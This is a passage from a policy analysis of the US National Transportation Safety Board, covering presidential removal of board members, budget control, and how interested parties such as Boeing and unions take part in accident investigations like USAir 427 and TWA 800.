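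Friedrich dismissed both of Brown's lawsuits on 31 October 2026. The conservative outlet RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) reports that she agreed Trump had violated the statute but held that it could not bind him. She counted investigating accidents, coordinating disaster response, helping law enforcement and issuing binding regulations as executive functions. She also found that Brown's statistics on the firing of Black officials did not establish discrimination, because they did not account for factors such as party and policy views. The docket showed no appeal by 16 November.

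This is one trial judge's decision, and a higher court could disagree. But if investigating accidents is by itself an executive function, Congress cannot restore the protection by taking away the NTSB's other duties, such as hearing pilots' appeals. Any federal investigation board with members appointed by the President would probably face the same problem.

*Slaughter* concerned removal, so the rules on appointment are still in the statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum (a minimum number of members) or a supermajority before a board may act. A supermajority rule could force the President's appointees to win over someone from the other party. The NTSB already requires a quorum of three. A quorum requirement gives some bargaining power to the Senate, which can refuse to confirm nominees until the President offers acceptable ones. It also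 lets the President stop a board from voting by dismissing enough members.

The Board may soon have only just enough members to vote. Trump made Michael Graham vice chairman for a three-year term in April 2026, but in August Graham announced that he would retire on 2 October. His departure would leave three members unless a new one arrived first, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026). With three members, a single resignation, illness or dismissal would stop the Board from voting.

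### Should investigators answer to an elected official?

The best argument for letting the President remove members is democratic accountability. In a passage from *Slaughter* that Texas Standard quotes, the Court reasoned that removable officials stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". NTSB members can remain in office after voters have rejected the President who chose them. They can compel companies to hand over documents and damage reputations by naming a cause, but voters have no direct way to remove them if they do the job badly.

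Defenders of independence can reply that a body which only recommends needs less control, because the decisions that bind the public stay with people voters can hold responsible. When the NTSB asks for a new rule on helicopter routes, for example, the FAA decides whether to adopt it, and the FAA's head answers to the President. Elected officials also choose the NTSB's members, write its statute and set its budget.

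This reply applies better to the NTSB's recommendations than to its powers to collect evidence, which are binding. But a company can challenge a subpoena in court, so those powers already have a check that does not involve the President. Removal for cause would be slower than dismissal by email, but it would still deal with a member who was lazy or corrupt.

Accountability through the President also works least well when the President's own agencies may be at fault. The 2025 collision near Washington involved an Army helicopter, and the FAA ran air traffic control; both agencies answer to the President. Voters can judge how a President has run them only if an investigator is free to explain what went wrong. When a body can only find causes and recommend changes, protecting its members from removal seems to do little harm to democracy and to be worthwhile.

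There is no good evidence yet that the removals have changed a finding. Homendy, a Democrat whom Biden had made chair, kept her post, and the Board still criticised the FAA over the Washington collision. But published reports would not show any criticism that members had decided to leave out.

### Control through money

A government can weaken an investigator through its budget, without dismissing anyone. US law requires the NTSB to send its budget requests to Congress at the same time as it sends them to the White House, so that Congress can see what the agency asked for. The NTSB sent Congress its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) with a letter stating that the request followed the White House budget office's guidance and reflected "the President's request". In the letter, the agency also thanked Trump for his "steadfast support". Congress therefore received the President's figure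 from the NTSB, which defeats much of the purpose of a direct request.

The figure was $187 million, including a one-time $42 million for moving the headquarters. The remaining $145 million was the same as in the previous two years, and $6 million less than Congress had authorised in 2024. The NTSB planned for 2% inflation in its non-pay costs, no pay rise for staff in 2027, and cuts to contracts, computer upgrades and investigative equipment.

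The NTSB's staff fell from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 on 30 September 2025. The agency attributed the drop to retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and expected more people to leave. Exemptions from the freeze helped it fill some investigative posts. Because it needed exemptions to hire investigators, the agency did not fully control its own staffing, even if the administration granted every request.

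These figures do not show that anyone cut the budget to punish the Board. Its annual funding had risen from $129.3 million in 2023 to $145 million in 2025, and the request would pay for a return to 445 staff. But cuts made only to save money can limit investigations as much as hostile ones. About 74% of the NTSB's budget pays its staff, so a large unexpected bill soon forces it to decide how many investigators to keep.

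The headquarters move could produce that kind of bill. The government's property agency required a new competition for the lease, and the NTSB warned that without the extra $42 million it would have to cut its safety staff significantly. Besides their domestic cases, those staff support about 450 new foreign investigations a year. With fewer staff, the NTSB could still open every investigation the law requires, but many would be slower or less thorough.

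Each year, Congress could ask the Board to report, alongside its budget request, how much it would have requested if the White House had not set the total. This would make clear who had decided against providing that amount, though it would not guarantee that the Board received it.

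## How outside parties take part in an investigation

The NTSB cannot employ specialists in every aircraft, locomotive and signalling system, so it uses specialists from the companies and unions whose conduct it is examining. These specialists all report to the NTSB while they work on a case, according to the agency's *The Party System*, last updated in March 2025.

### Who gets in

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an organisation can become a party only if its employees, functions, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff. After the imagined derailment, the railway and the maker of the signalling would meet both conditions. A passengers' association would probably meet neither. Except for the FAA, even organisations that qualify have no right to join, because the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties.

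The NTSB also vets the people each party sends. Where practicable, a party should not send anyone directly involved in the accident, so a railway could not normally send the signaller who was on duty at the time. The NTSB also excludes senior executives with no relevant expertise. It accepts outside consultants only in very rare cases, because it wants people who know the party's own equipment and operations.

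A party may not choose a representative who holds a legal position or who also represents claimants or insurers. A brake engineer can help establish whether the brakes worked, but a lawyer owes loyalty to a client and would have reason to steer the group away from damaging facts or to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Insurers and claimants have money at stake in the findings.

But the railway also has money at stake, and its engineers are taking part in the investigation. The NTSB addresses this partly by having each representative sign a *Certification of Party Representative*. Representatives certify that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation, and accept that a party may not withhold relevant information. The company may still use facts from the investigation in court later, but it gives up the right to claim legal privilege over information or records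 it received by taking part. Staff of other federal agencies do not have to sign, but the same limits apply to them.

Lawyers for accident victims have objected to the NTSB's protection for safety information that companies volunteer. When the NTSB revised its rules in 2017, the head of the aviation section of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, argued that a manufacturer could hide evidence from a civil case by giving it to the NTSB as voluntary safety information. The NTSB kept the protection and promised separate guidance. As written, the rule covers only material unrelated to the NTSB's use of its investigative powers, so it should not shield a test report on a part that failed in the crash under investigation.

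### Inside a working group

The investigator-in-charge names the parties at an organisational meeting near the scene and assigns their staff to groups. Each party appoints a coordinator, who is its official contact with the NTSB and is responsible for its staff's behaviour. The coordinator has to be senior enough to obtain a test result or maintenance file from the company without waiting for approval.

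An NTSB investigator chairs every group. Parties join only the groups where they have something to contribute, so the drivers' union might help reconstruct the driver's shift but not join the group examining the track. The NTSB may show one party's confidential information to the others during the investigation, but it tries to keep it from spreading further.

Group members must tell the chair immediately about anything they find, and may tell their own coordinator only once the chair knows. For example, if a railway engineer notices that someone has altered an inspection record, the NTSB should hear about it before the railway does. The coordinators meet the investigator-in-charge at the end of most working days to review what each group has found and decide what to look at next.

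Before anyone leaves the scene, the group completes field notes, which every member reviews and signs. The chair tries to settle any disagreement. If that fails, the dissenting member still signs, but writes the objection next to the disputed passage. The signed notes make it harder for a company to later dispute facts its representative accepted. For example, a railway whose engineer has signed for a measurement of the train's brake pressure will struggle to dispute the number once its implications become clear.

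When the chair later drafts the factual report, the members can correct it but cannot veto it, because the chair is responsible for the final text. Objections that the chair cannot resolve go to a technical review meeting.

The NTSB also controls what parties do with what they learn. Before the 2017 revision, its guidance required a representative to get the investigator-in-charge's permission before telling anyone else in the company. The current rule lets a party inform staff who need the information to deal with a safety problem, provided it tells the investigator-in-charge about any planned improvement before making it. This change is sensible because a railway that learns of a dangerous fault should be able to check its other trains that day.

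Public comment is much more restricted. A party may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, and the NTSB's release of a fact does not permit the party to discuss it. Under the older guidance, parties also had to keep their opinions about the cause to themselves until the Board adopted its final report. Hart said the NTSB should be the media's only source because it is unbiased and can put each fact in the context of the whole investigation. As a result, a union may have to stay silent for a year or more while newspapers blame one of its members.

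### The point at which parties leave

Once the parties have checked the facts, they leave the joint work and NTSB staff do the analysis alone. After that, a party can argue its case mainly through its written submission. In its guidance, the NTSB asks parties to send each other copies of their submissions. The investigator-in-charge sets a deadline, which falls before the NTSB publishes notice of the Board meeting if there is going to be one. The submissions are public, so anyone can compare the conclusions a manufacturer wanted with those the Board reached.

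This separation is harder to maintain in a long investigation than in a short one. It was particularly hard to maintain after the crash of USAir flight 427, when the parties had years to argue about what the same evidence meant.

### USAir flight 427

On 8 September 1994 a USAir Boeing 737-300 was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather when it flew into the turbulent wake of a Boeing 727 at least four miles ahead. The 737 rolled left, dived and hit the ground less than 30 seconds later, killing all 132 people aboard.

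According to the NTSB, the impact had broken the aircraft into small fragments, and its flight data recorder had stored only 11 kinds of measurement. These did not include the pilots' use of the pedals that control the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. The investigation lasted four and a half years and included two public hearings.

By September 1997, when the main submissions arrived, the parties largely agreed that the rudder had swung fully to the left soon after the aircraft met the wake. They disagreed about whether a pilot had pressed and held the left pedal, or whether the rudder had moved without the pilots' command or against it.

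Boeing leaned towards blaming the pilots but did not directly accuse them. It argued that the wake had startled the crew and that nothing proved a fault in the aircraft, so a pilot's sustained push on the left pedal was a "plausible" explanation that the Board had to consider seriously. According to AVweb's *USAir 427*, which summarises three of the submissions, Boeing also argued that the Board's own standards required "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence before it could name a cause, and that the Board therefore could not say why the rudder had moved. The standard came from the NTSB's report on a United Airlines 737 that crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, in which it had considered two explanations and found conclusive evidence for neither.

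The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, blamed the power control unit, the hydraulic device that moves the rudder. A valve inside the unit has two slides, one within the other. ALPA argued that the outer slide had jammed and the inner one had then travelled too far, which drove the rudder to its limit. It pointed out that such a jam would leave no marks, so the absence of marks on the valve did not rule one out.

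In a second submission in 1998, ALPA added that the NTSB's simulations could reproduce three 737 upsets (the Pittsburgh crash, the Colorado Springs crash and an Eastwind Airlines incident) by assuming this same jam. In each case the rudder had moved at the speed a jam would produce. ALPA thought it extremely unlikely that three different pilots had happened to press the pedal at that rate.

The other three submissions split along similar lines. USAir, which employed the pilots, also concluded that the rudder had moved without their command or against it. It added that Boeing had never told airlines that the wing controls could not counter a fully deflected rudder below a certain speed. Parker Hannifin, which made the power control unit, said the unit had passed its tests when new in 1987 and again in 1992, and then both just after the crash and in August 1997. The FAA, which had certified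 the aircraft, did not believe there was enough evidence to establish a rudder failure.

None of the five organisations concluded that its own product, staff or approval had caused the crash. This is a good reason to have someone else do the analysis, even though it does not prove any of them wrong.

The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) begins its analysis by ruling out other causes, including a bomb, a collision, a broken rudder cable and a fault in the system that makes small automatic rudder corrections. Another aircraft's wake could not have caused the crash by itself. In flight tests, wakes tended to push the aircraft back out, and the pilots recovered without difficulty. That left only a pilot's input or a mechanical fault to explain the rudder's movement.

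Boeing's and the NTSB's reconstructions fitted the recorded flight data about equally well. In Boeing's, a pilot pressed the left pedal, eased off briefly, then pressed it again and held it until the aircraft hit the ground. In the NTSB's, the pilot pressed the right pedal but the rudder went left. The NTSB therefore considered which reconstruction required more believable behaviour from the pilots.

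Boeing's account did badly on this test. The aircraft was already swinging left when the supposed push on the left pedal began, and the pilots would have felt a sideways force that they had trained for years to correct with the right pedal. The first officer had also just stopped the leftward roll by turning the control wheel to the right, so he had little reason to apply full left rudder.

The cockpit voice recorder provided further evidence. It picked up the first officer grunting as the rudder moved. One speech expert judged that he was struggling unusually hard, as if a control were resisting him. Few normal actions in a 737 take that much effort. The only explanation the NTSB could find for the louder grunts was that he was pushing against a pedal that was not responding properly.

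Boeing's account also required a pilot to have held the wrong pedal down for at least ten seconds while the aircraft banked more and more steeply. Boeing cited four incidents in which 737 pilots had briefly applied opposing controls after a surprise, but all four crews had kept control and landed safely. The NTSB searched its own records, Boeing's and those of foreign investigators, and found no case in which a pilot had held extreme rudder in the wrong direction throughout a sustained upset.

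Parker Hannifin's remaining point was that the unit worked. In the most severe of the NTSB's tests, investigators fed the valve hydraulic fluid about 180 degrees hotter than its housing. The valve from the crashed aircraft jammed repeatedly, while a new one never did. The jams left no marks, and the valve could still pass the maker's acceptance test afterwards, so passing that test did not rule out a jam in flight. But the NTSB acknowledged that the temperature difference was greater than it would expect in normal operation, so its test showed only that a jam was possible.

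In March 1999 the Board adopted a probable cause close to ALPA's account. It found that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because the outer slide had jammed and the inner slide had travelled too far.

The words "most likely" mattered because Boeing had asked for conclusive proof. The Board's lower standard seems right for a body that exists to prevent the next accident, though it would be too low for convicting someone of a crime. The fault leaves no physical evidence, so the Board could never have named it if it had required such evidence.

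The NTSB's simulations also depended on Boeing's models of the aircraft's controls, aerodynamics and engines, although the NTSB wrote its own equations to calculate the aircraft's motion from the resulting forces. Without Boeing's data, the NTSB could not have tested Boeing's theory so closely.

Besides working with the parties, the NTSB set up an independent panel of technical advisers, for the first time in any of its investigations, to review its team's work and suggest further tests. The panel helped it identify the jam caused by temperature. When every expert on a component works for a company with a stake in the findings, a panel like this is probably worth the cost.

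The parties also kept communicating with the NTSB after their submissions. Boeing presented a refined version of its analysis at a technical review in October 1997, filed a supplement in August 1998, and sent numerous letters during the investigation. Although Boeing took no part in writing the NTSB's analysis, it had many chances to influence the people who wrote it.

Meanwhile, the aircraft became safer even though the parties did not agree on the cause. In June 1997, before the main submissions were in, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a redesigned power control unit to every 737 by August 1999. Boeing worked on the redesign while maintaining that no one had shown the old unit to be at fault. One of the NTSB's reasons for admitting parties is that they see the evidence as it emerges and can act on it early.

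### What happens when a party breaks the rules

The NTSB can suspend or remove a party that ignores instructions, withholds information or disrupts the investigation. It can also sanction a party for sending a lawyer as its representative or failing to sign the statement on time.

A company that loses its party status also loses its places in the working groups, where it saw the evidence early and had a chance to correct the draft facts. The NTSB can still subpoena its records and staff. For a manufacturer that may need to fix a fault or defend its reputation, exclusion could hurt far more than the NTSB's small civil penalties.

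But excluding a company also hurts the NTSB, which admitted the company for its expertise. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against a manufacturer whose product nobody else understands. It is also weak against the FAA, which has a guaranteed place in aviation investigations.

The best-known disputes over party conduct involved American Airlines (2010 to 2011), Tesla (2018) and Boeing (2024). The NTSB's announcements from those years are the primary record of each breach and sanction.

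### Other ways to take part

Other countries set different limits on what outside organisations may do. Some let them take part in the analysis, and several show them the draft report before publication.

| Form of participation | Who takes part | At what stage | Do they see the draft report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB parties | Organisations involved in the accident that can supply technical staff | Fact-finding, then a written submission | Only their group's draft of the facts |
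| Accredited representatives and their advisers | States with a stake in an air accident; advisers may come from manufacturers or airlines | Fact-finding and discussion of causes | Yes, through their state, which may comment |
| Canadian observers | People designated by a minister or invited by the TSB because of a direct interest | Fact-finding, under an investigator's supervision | Not as observers, but the TSB sends the draft to anyone with a direct interest in its findings |
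| British participation and consultation | Manufacturers, regulators, operators and others | Fact-finding, analysis and formal consultation | Yes, during consultation |
| Australian consultation | Anyone the Australian Transport Safety Bureau considers appropriate | After investigators have written a draft | Yes, in confidence |
| Victims' families in the United States | Relatives of the people killed or hurt | Private briefings and public meetings | No |

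Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) goes furthest in involving outside parties in the analysis. Philip Sleight, one of its investigators, explained why in ISASI Forum (2013), the magazine of an international society of air accident investigators. When groups only collect facts, he argued, each sees only its own part of the problem, and months can pass before anyone considers the facts together. Often only the manufacturer fully understands a complex system. The AAIB therefore discusses the evidence with all the participants as it comes in, and uses their disagreements to decide what to test next.

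Sleight cited the AAIB's investigation of the 2008 Boeing 777 accident at Heathrow. The participants spoke by telephone daily or weekly and met in person, sometimes at the laboratories testing fuel and engines. They found the meetings so useful that some asked for more.

The AAIB makes the final decision on its findings, can expel a participant, and may record a well-founded disagreement in the final report. Sleight acknowledged that some participants will try to steer an investigation, but thought that investigators notice this sooner when everyone is in the room. He was describing his own organisation's method and gave examples of it working, but did not compare it with the American one. In the USAir case, his approach would probably have exposed the disagreement earlier, but it would also have given Boeing years to argue its theory in person to the people writing the report.

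Under international rules, an American manufacturer can be more involved in analyzing a crash abroad than one at home. When an American-built aircraft crashes in another country, the NTSB usually acts as the accredited representative and may appoint the manufacturer's engineers as its technical advisers. They work under the NTSB's supervision and its rules on releasing information. The NTSB can use their advice when it discusses the causes and comments on the draft report. In a domestic investigation, the same engineers would have to leave before the analysis began.

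Annex 13 requires accredited representatives to give the investigating state all the relevant information they have, and forbids them to reveal the investigation's progress or findings without that state's consent. They may still report to their own governments so that a regulator can act on a danger. If the investigators do not accept a state's comments on the draft report, that state can ask them to attach the comments to the final report.

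Consulting people on a draft report lets anyone it criticises correct mistakes before the public reads them. Canadian and Australian law restrict what recipients may do with the draft, which limits leaks but hides any pressure recipients put on the investigators. In the American system, anyone can read a party's submission, but the party has to write it without knowing what the NTSB staff will propose. The Dutch practice of publishing the board's responses to comments on its draft seems the best compromise, because people can correct the report and the public can see what they tried to change.

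Families have the weakest position in the American system. Losing a relative does not entitle someone to be a party to an NTSB investigation, and the ban on claimants' representatives excludes any expert working on a family's lawsuit. The NTSB gives families extensive help in the first days and more later if they ask. After an airline crash, federal law requires it to brief families before it briefs the public, wherever practicable. Families can watch the Board's final meeting but cannot speak. Hart noted that the NTSB invites the public as well as the parties to submit analysis to the docket, so a family with access to an engineer can at least put an argument on the record.

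There are practical reasons for this. Most relatives cannot help interpret a damaged valve, and a working group could not include hundreds of them. But the families of those killed at Muan wanted a formal role because they did not trust the people establishing the facts, and a briefing does little to address that distrust. An investigation body could let families jointly nominate one technical expert to join the fact-finding on the same terms as a manufacturer's engineer. The expert would have to stay out of the families' lawsuits and keep the investigation's information confidential, even from the families, until it is released.

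## Whether interested parties help or bias an investigation

Whether the NTSB should work with companies and unions that may have contributed to an accident depends on how much they alone know and how much of it they will share. Debate over this practice, known as the party system, intensified in the 1990s after a series of difficult airline crashes. By July 1998 the agency's chairman, Jim Hall, had asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to review the system.

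### What the parties contribute

A manufacturer knows its own product better than any investigator. Suppose the signalling had logged an obscure fault code an hour before the imagined train derailed. The maker's engineer might recognise it at once, while an outsider could spend weeks on it. This gap in knowledge probably widens as equipment becomes more complex. In Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (December 1999), Cynthia Lebow, who directed the RAND study, said a large airliner had 30 million points of data and that a glitch in one system could set off a glitch in another.

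The parties also supply people whom the NTSB doesn't have to employ. Speaking to aviation lawyers in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall (1998) doubted that an agency of about 400 people could finish its investigations on time without the parties' help, unless its resources grew greatly.

In *The National Transportation Safety Board*, Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010) proposed the NTSB as a model for managing systemic risk (the risk that one failure will spread through a whole system) in finance and other industries. According to them, the agency's small staff can call on a much larger network of experts from other government agencies and private companies. They argued that because the NTSB encourages all interested parties to take part, it can produce definitive analyses of even the most complex accidents, and recommendations that people can act on.

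As evidence, they pointed to the fall in transport deaths when regulators and companies adopted the NTSB's recommendations. This suggests the recommendations were good, but it is weak evidence that the parties improved them. Deaths also fell because of better engines, training and air traffic control, and an investigator working alone might have proposed many of the same changes. The claim about "all interested parties" is also too broad, since the NTSB does not admit injured passengers or the families of the dead.

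Supporters also argue that the parties counter one another's bias. Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB as chairman of the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon that for every force steering an investigation one way, there were equal and opposite forces. After the derailment, for example, the railway might blame the signals, the signalling company might blame the driver, and the drivers' union might blame the length of the shift. Each would look for holes in the others' accounts. The USAir flight 427 investigation supports Mineta up to a point. Boeing put forward a theory about the pilots, and the pilots' union answered with an argument about a jammed valve that was close to the one the Board adopted.

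But rivalry only works if the rivals' interests differ. After a United Airlines 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, key parts of its rudder system disappeared for months during Boeing and United's examination, then turned up at a United facility in San Francisco. The NTSB thought this was an honest mistake. Then Boeing and United found a rudder problem on another 737 during routine maintenance and ran their own tests before telling the NTSB, which publicly criticised them. A manufacturer and an airline would normally compete to avoid blame, but here both preferred to wait before telling the NTSB.

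Parties can also fix a hazard before the final report. Hall's favourite example was the 737 rudder. Boeing found in its own tests that the rudder system could jam, took the result to the NTSB, and redesigned the part at a cost of well over $100 million. Yet Boeing resisted the obvious conclusion from the damaging data it had shared when it made its submissions on the USAir crash. This seems like a good argument for the NTSB's practice of analysing the facts without the parties.

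### Whose confidence increases

People may be more willing to accept findings they helped to establish. In the USAir case, the parties accepted most of the facts but not the finding on the cause.

A federal aviation commission chaired by Mineta also wanted to let parties contribute to the analysis, reasoning that "everyone's confidence would go up". Hall replied that the parties' confidence would certainly go up, but that anyone left out would probably become even more suspicious. He noted that the people who considered themselves stakeholders in a crash investigation had once been a fairly small group, but now included victims' families and their lawyers.

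People's views of the party system tend to match their position in it. Unions, which the NTSB admits to investigations, like it. Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *TTD Fully Supports NTSB Accident Investigation Party Process* is a letter to the agency on behalf of 32 unions. Sleight, the British investigator, reported that participants in his branch's meetings asked for more. Lawyers for the families, whom the NTSB keeps out, mostly dislike the party system.

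This testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer, and there is little other evidence on trust. It would be more informative to interview the same participants before and after an investigation, or to compare how readily parties and non-parties adopt recommendations from the same case. The comparison would need care because the NTSB probably asks more of a company whose product failed than of one that was merely nearby.

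### What the parties may hold back

Many parties expect to be sued. Experts thought the 1999 EgyptAir crash could cost the companies involved up to $600 million, Salon reported. With that much money at stake, an engineer may protect their employer without being told to.

Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led a working group that included party members, thought it naive to expect anything else. Asked whether he had met deliberate delays, shadings or misleading statements, he answered "All the time". Mineta could not recall a party member who had been found to withhold information. They may both have been right, because Herlihy was describing what he saw in daily work, most of which would never have reached a congressional committee. But his is only one account, and he had since gone into private practice as an investigator.

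Participation can also help a company in court. Parties see evidence as it emerges, while people suing them usually cannot get the wreckage, maintenance records or recorder data until the NTSB finishes its investigation, as Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains. Green and Pounian (2016), in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*, pointed out that the deadline for filing a lawsuit may be approaching by then. They also objected that a manufacturer may carry out important tests itself or take apart the wreckage of its own aircraft. Green and Pounian represent victims' families professionally, but anyone can check their complaints about procedure.

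Terry O'Reilly, who represented families after the TWA flight 800 crash, wanted the NTSB to admit the families' experts too. Lebow feared that lawyers would then rush to sign up clients, and said families inherently lack expertise in how aircraft are built and flown. Carl Vogt, a former NTSB chairman, answered that the agency does not decide liability, so it has no plaintiffs and defendants to balance.

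Vogt explains why the NTSB doesn't owe the families an equal place, but doesn't address whether fact-finding suffers without them. Lebow's objection is a good argument against admitting every law firm's consultant, but a much weaker one against admitting a single expert whom the families nominate jointly.

### A father's petition

Outsiders have few remedies if they think a party has influenced an investigation's result. On 20 April 2006 Georgina Joshi was flying a small Cessna towards the airport near Bloomington, Indiana, when it hit trees, killing her and her four passengers. The NTSB concluded that she had descended too low on her approach in mist and darkness.

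Her father, Yatish Joshi, hired a forensic engineering firm. Using radar and air traffic control data, some of which the NTSB had not considered, the firm concluded that another aircraft had strayed into her path and forced her to evade it. This finding implicated the FAA's controllers. Joshi sued the FAA, which settled, and he obtained a Justice Department letter suggesting that a court might have found merit in some of his claims.

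Joshi then asked the NTSB to reconsider. It reviewed the firm's work, found fault with the method and the conclusions, and kept its finding. He went to a federal appeals court, complaining among other things that the FAA had taken part in an investigation of its own controllers. The court held that it had no power to review either the finding or the FAA's role, as Green and Pounian recount.

The NTSB may well have been right about the crash. A settlement is not an admission, and the firm was working for the pilot's father. But the NTSB had let the FAA into the investigation, and only the NTSB could judge whether the FAA's involvement had distorted it. A review by someone who had not worked on the original case would have been more convincing, even if it had reached the same conclusion.

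### When investigators stay at home

The rules for working groups assume that an NTSB investigator is there to lead them, but at small crashes there often isn't one. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By*, an analysis of the NTSB's aviation cases from 2015 to 2023, found that the agency initially planned to send staff to an average of 14.1% of them each year. It did not travel to at least 21.8% of the fatal ones, although that average is raised considerably by the pandemic year of 2020, when it did not travel to 77.3%.

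In these cases the FAA or others handle the scene. Joe Sedor, the chief technical adviser in the NTSB's aviation office, insisted that the agency keeps control and does "not delegate the investigation". But an FAA employee can stand in for the NTSB after one basic course in accident investigation, with further training when practicable. The NTSB's job advertisements ask for experience leading or participating in multiple complex investigations.

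The lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece died near Buffalo, New York, in October 2020, in one of the fatal crashes the NTSB did not attend. NTSB staff examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later, found no mechanical failure that would explain the crash, and attributed it to the pilot losing control "for undetermined reasons". Sedor believed they had lost no information by staying away, but Barnes's partner, Ellen Sturm, thought that someone could have missed or mishandled something.

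When an investigation body relies on other people to collect evidence, it is hard to prove whether bias affected what they collected. If the only people at a scene work for the agency that supervises pilots and air traffic, nobody else is there to notice what they overlook. Bias may therefore be a worse problem in minor cases, which get little attention, than in famous ones.

### TWA flight 800 and the missing study

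After a Boeing 747 operating as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, the NTSB and the parties formed more than 18 groups. One issue was whether the air conditioning equipment sat too close to the centre fuel tank and helped create flammable vapour inside it. Boeing strongly disputed this theory and told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving it.

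Boeing did have a study that found potential vapour problems on 747s, and company officials discussed it openly in 1999 at a conference on the safety of the military version. According to Salon, it took three years, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, Congress's auditors and a freedom of information request before Boeing acknowledged and released the study. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

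Boeing's explanation is possible, and in a way more worrying than concealment, because a rule against withholding information can only work on what the company's representatives know about. If the commercial engineers had never heard of the military study, they could have signed every NTSB form in good faith and still given a false answer.

The case also shows a weakness in Mineta's theory of opposing forces. TWA and the unions had good reason to want the study, but they couldn't ask for it because they didn't know it existed. People outside the investigation finally got it released. Rivals are good at challenging a bad interpretation of shared evidence, but they are much less useful when one company holds the evidence privately.

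The NTSB issued its urgent recommendation about fuel vapour in 1996 despite the omission. But Elias notes that airlines never took interim measures that satisfied the NTSB, and that better technology took years of research. A Boeing study might have made that delay harder to defend, though we can't know.

A sensible response would be to make a senior executive certify that the company has searched every division, including its military business, for studies on the suspected fault. The NTSB could then use its subpoena power when an answer looks incomplete. Salon reported that the agency rarely used this power because it preferred to rely on trust and cooperation. That preference is understandable, since the agency will need the same manufacturer's help after the next crash.

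A party's behaviour has caused trouble in rail as well as aviation, as with Norfolk Southern's conduct after the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio.

### What RAND found

Hall gave his reasons for commissioning the study in 1998. Major American airlines had gone 27 months without a passenger death until July 1994, when a USAir aircraft crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina. A long series of accidents followed, several of them extraordinarily complex, and Hall thought that they and an aggressive press had put the party system under stress. He wanted recommendations he could take to Congress. Salon reported that he had bowed to political pressure and that the study cost $400,000.

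RAND's Institute for Civil Justice did the work. Its full report, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), used quantitative and qualitative methods to examine the NTSB's staffing, training and facilities, as well as its use of parties. Lebow gave Congress some early results in May 1999. NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42. Forty percent of the most experienced employees reported getting no training, and RAND judged the agency's pay uncompetitive.

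Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Safety in the Skies* that involving interested parties works well under most circumstances, although conflicts of interest may damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They found that concern had grown because a major crash could now bring a company far greater damages and harm to its reputation, and because the NTSB's findings had become more important in the resulting lawsuits. They also criticised the agency's poor control of information and its lack of training and equipment. Aviation Week's article *Rand Corp. Says NTSB 'Is Nearing the Breaking Point'* led with the shortage of resources.

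In *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air disaster victims' group, Kahl (2001) concluded from the study that parties do not always volunteer relevant information, so investigators have to ask the right questions and judge whether the answers are right. That is difficult for investigators who are exhausted and years behind on the technology. If Kahl is right, the NTSB's dependence on parties is most dangerous when its own staff are weakest, which is also when it needs the parties most.

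I would be cautious about the favourable half of RAND's verdict, however.

When a company successfully hides a document, the investigation seems to have gone well, so the number of known failures is a minimum. The Boeing study came to light only because powerful people outside the NTSB went looking for it.

Lebow's summary was "mend it, don't end it". RAND strongly recommended making experts with less at stake, such as government laboratories and academics, full members of the process instead of occasional advisers. It proposed that the NTSB start by surveying the country's federal laboratories, universities and independent companies to see which could help, then sign formal agreements with them. RAND also wanted outsiders to be able to petition for reconsideration when a lawsuit turned up new evidence.

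The NTSB's later record on these points is mixed. Elias covers the position up to 2006.

| What RAND recommended | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Formal agreements with outside laboratories | By 2006 the NTSB had agreements with NASA and worked closely with several defence laboratories |
| Outside experts as full participants | By 2006 they still had only a supporting role |
| Better training | The NTSB opened an academy in 2003, but used its classrooms less than 10% of the available time in 2005 |
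| Strategic staffing | The agency had about 400 staff in 1998, 396 in 2006 and 416 in September 2025 |
| Petitions from people who are not parties | The NTSB considered Yatish Joshi's petition and rejected it |

The NTSB therefore took up the parts that left the party system unchanged. For at least the first six years, it did not make the change that would have most reduced the parties' influence.

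### Pressure on the wording

Parties can also try to influence a report after the fact-finding is over. In November 2001 the tail fin of an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines flight 587 broke off over New York. Investigators had to weigh the design of the rudder controls against the way American had trained its pilots to use them. Airbus had an interest in a report that blamed the training, and American in one that blamed the design.

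Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB when it issued its report, said both companies had intensely pressured Board members over the conclusions and the wording. She said lobbying had caused delay but had never changed the outcome of an investigation.

The NTSB's Board then voted, with two members dissenting, to reorder the causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the rudder design and less to the training. Supporters of the change argued that the new recommendations were mostly about the rudder system, because the NTSB had already issued its recommendations on training. The dissenters argued that the change played down the training that had led to the pilot's actions.

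This doesn't show that American's lobbying worked. Airbus was lobbying too, and any decision would have pleased one of them. But the public could see the vote and not the conversations before it, so nobody outside could rule out that American's lobbying had worked. Elias suggested that policymakers might consider more formal rules for contact between parties and the NTSB. Publishing a record of every such contact with a Board member would be an easy first step.

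Other countries have had disputes at the same stage. One concerned American comments on the Dutch Safety Board's draft report about Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Another followed the leak of a draft accident report to the Japanese railway company JR West. Publishing comments and responses, as the Dutch now do, helps with influence through comments but not with leaks, which let a company respond in private without the other participants knowing it can.

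### Air India flight 171

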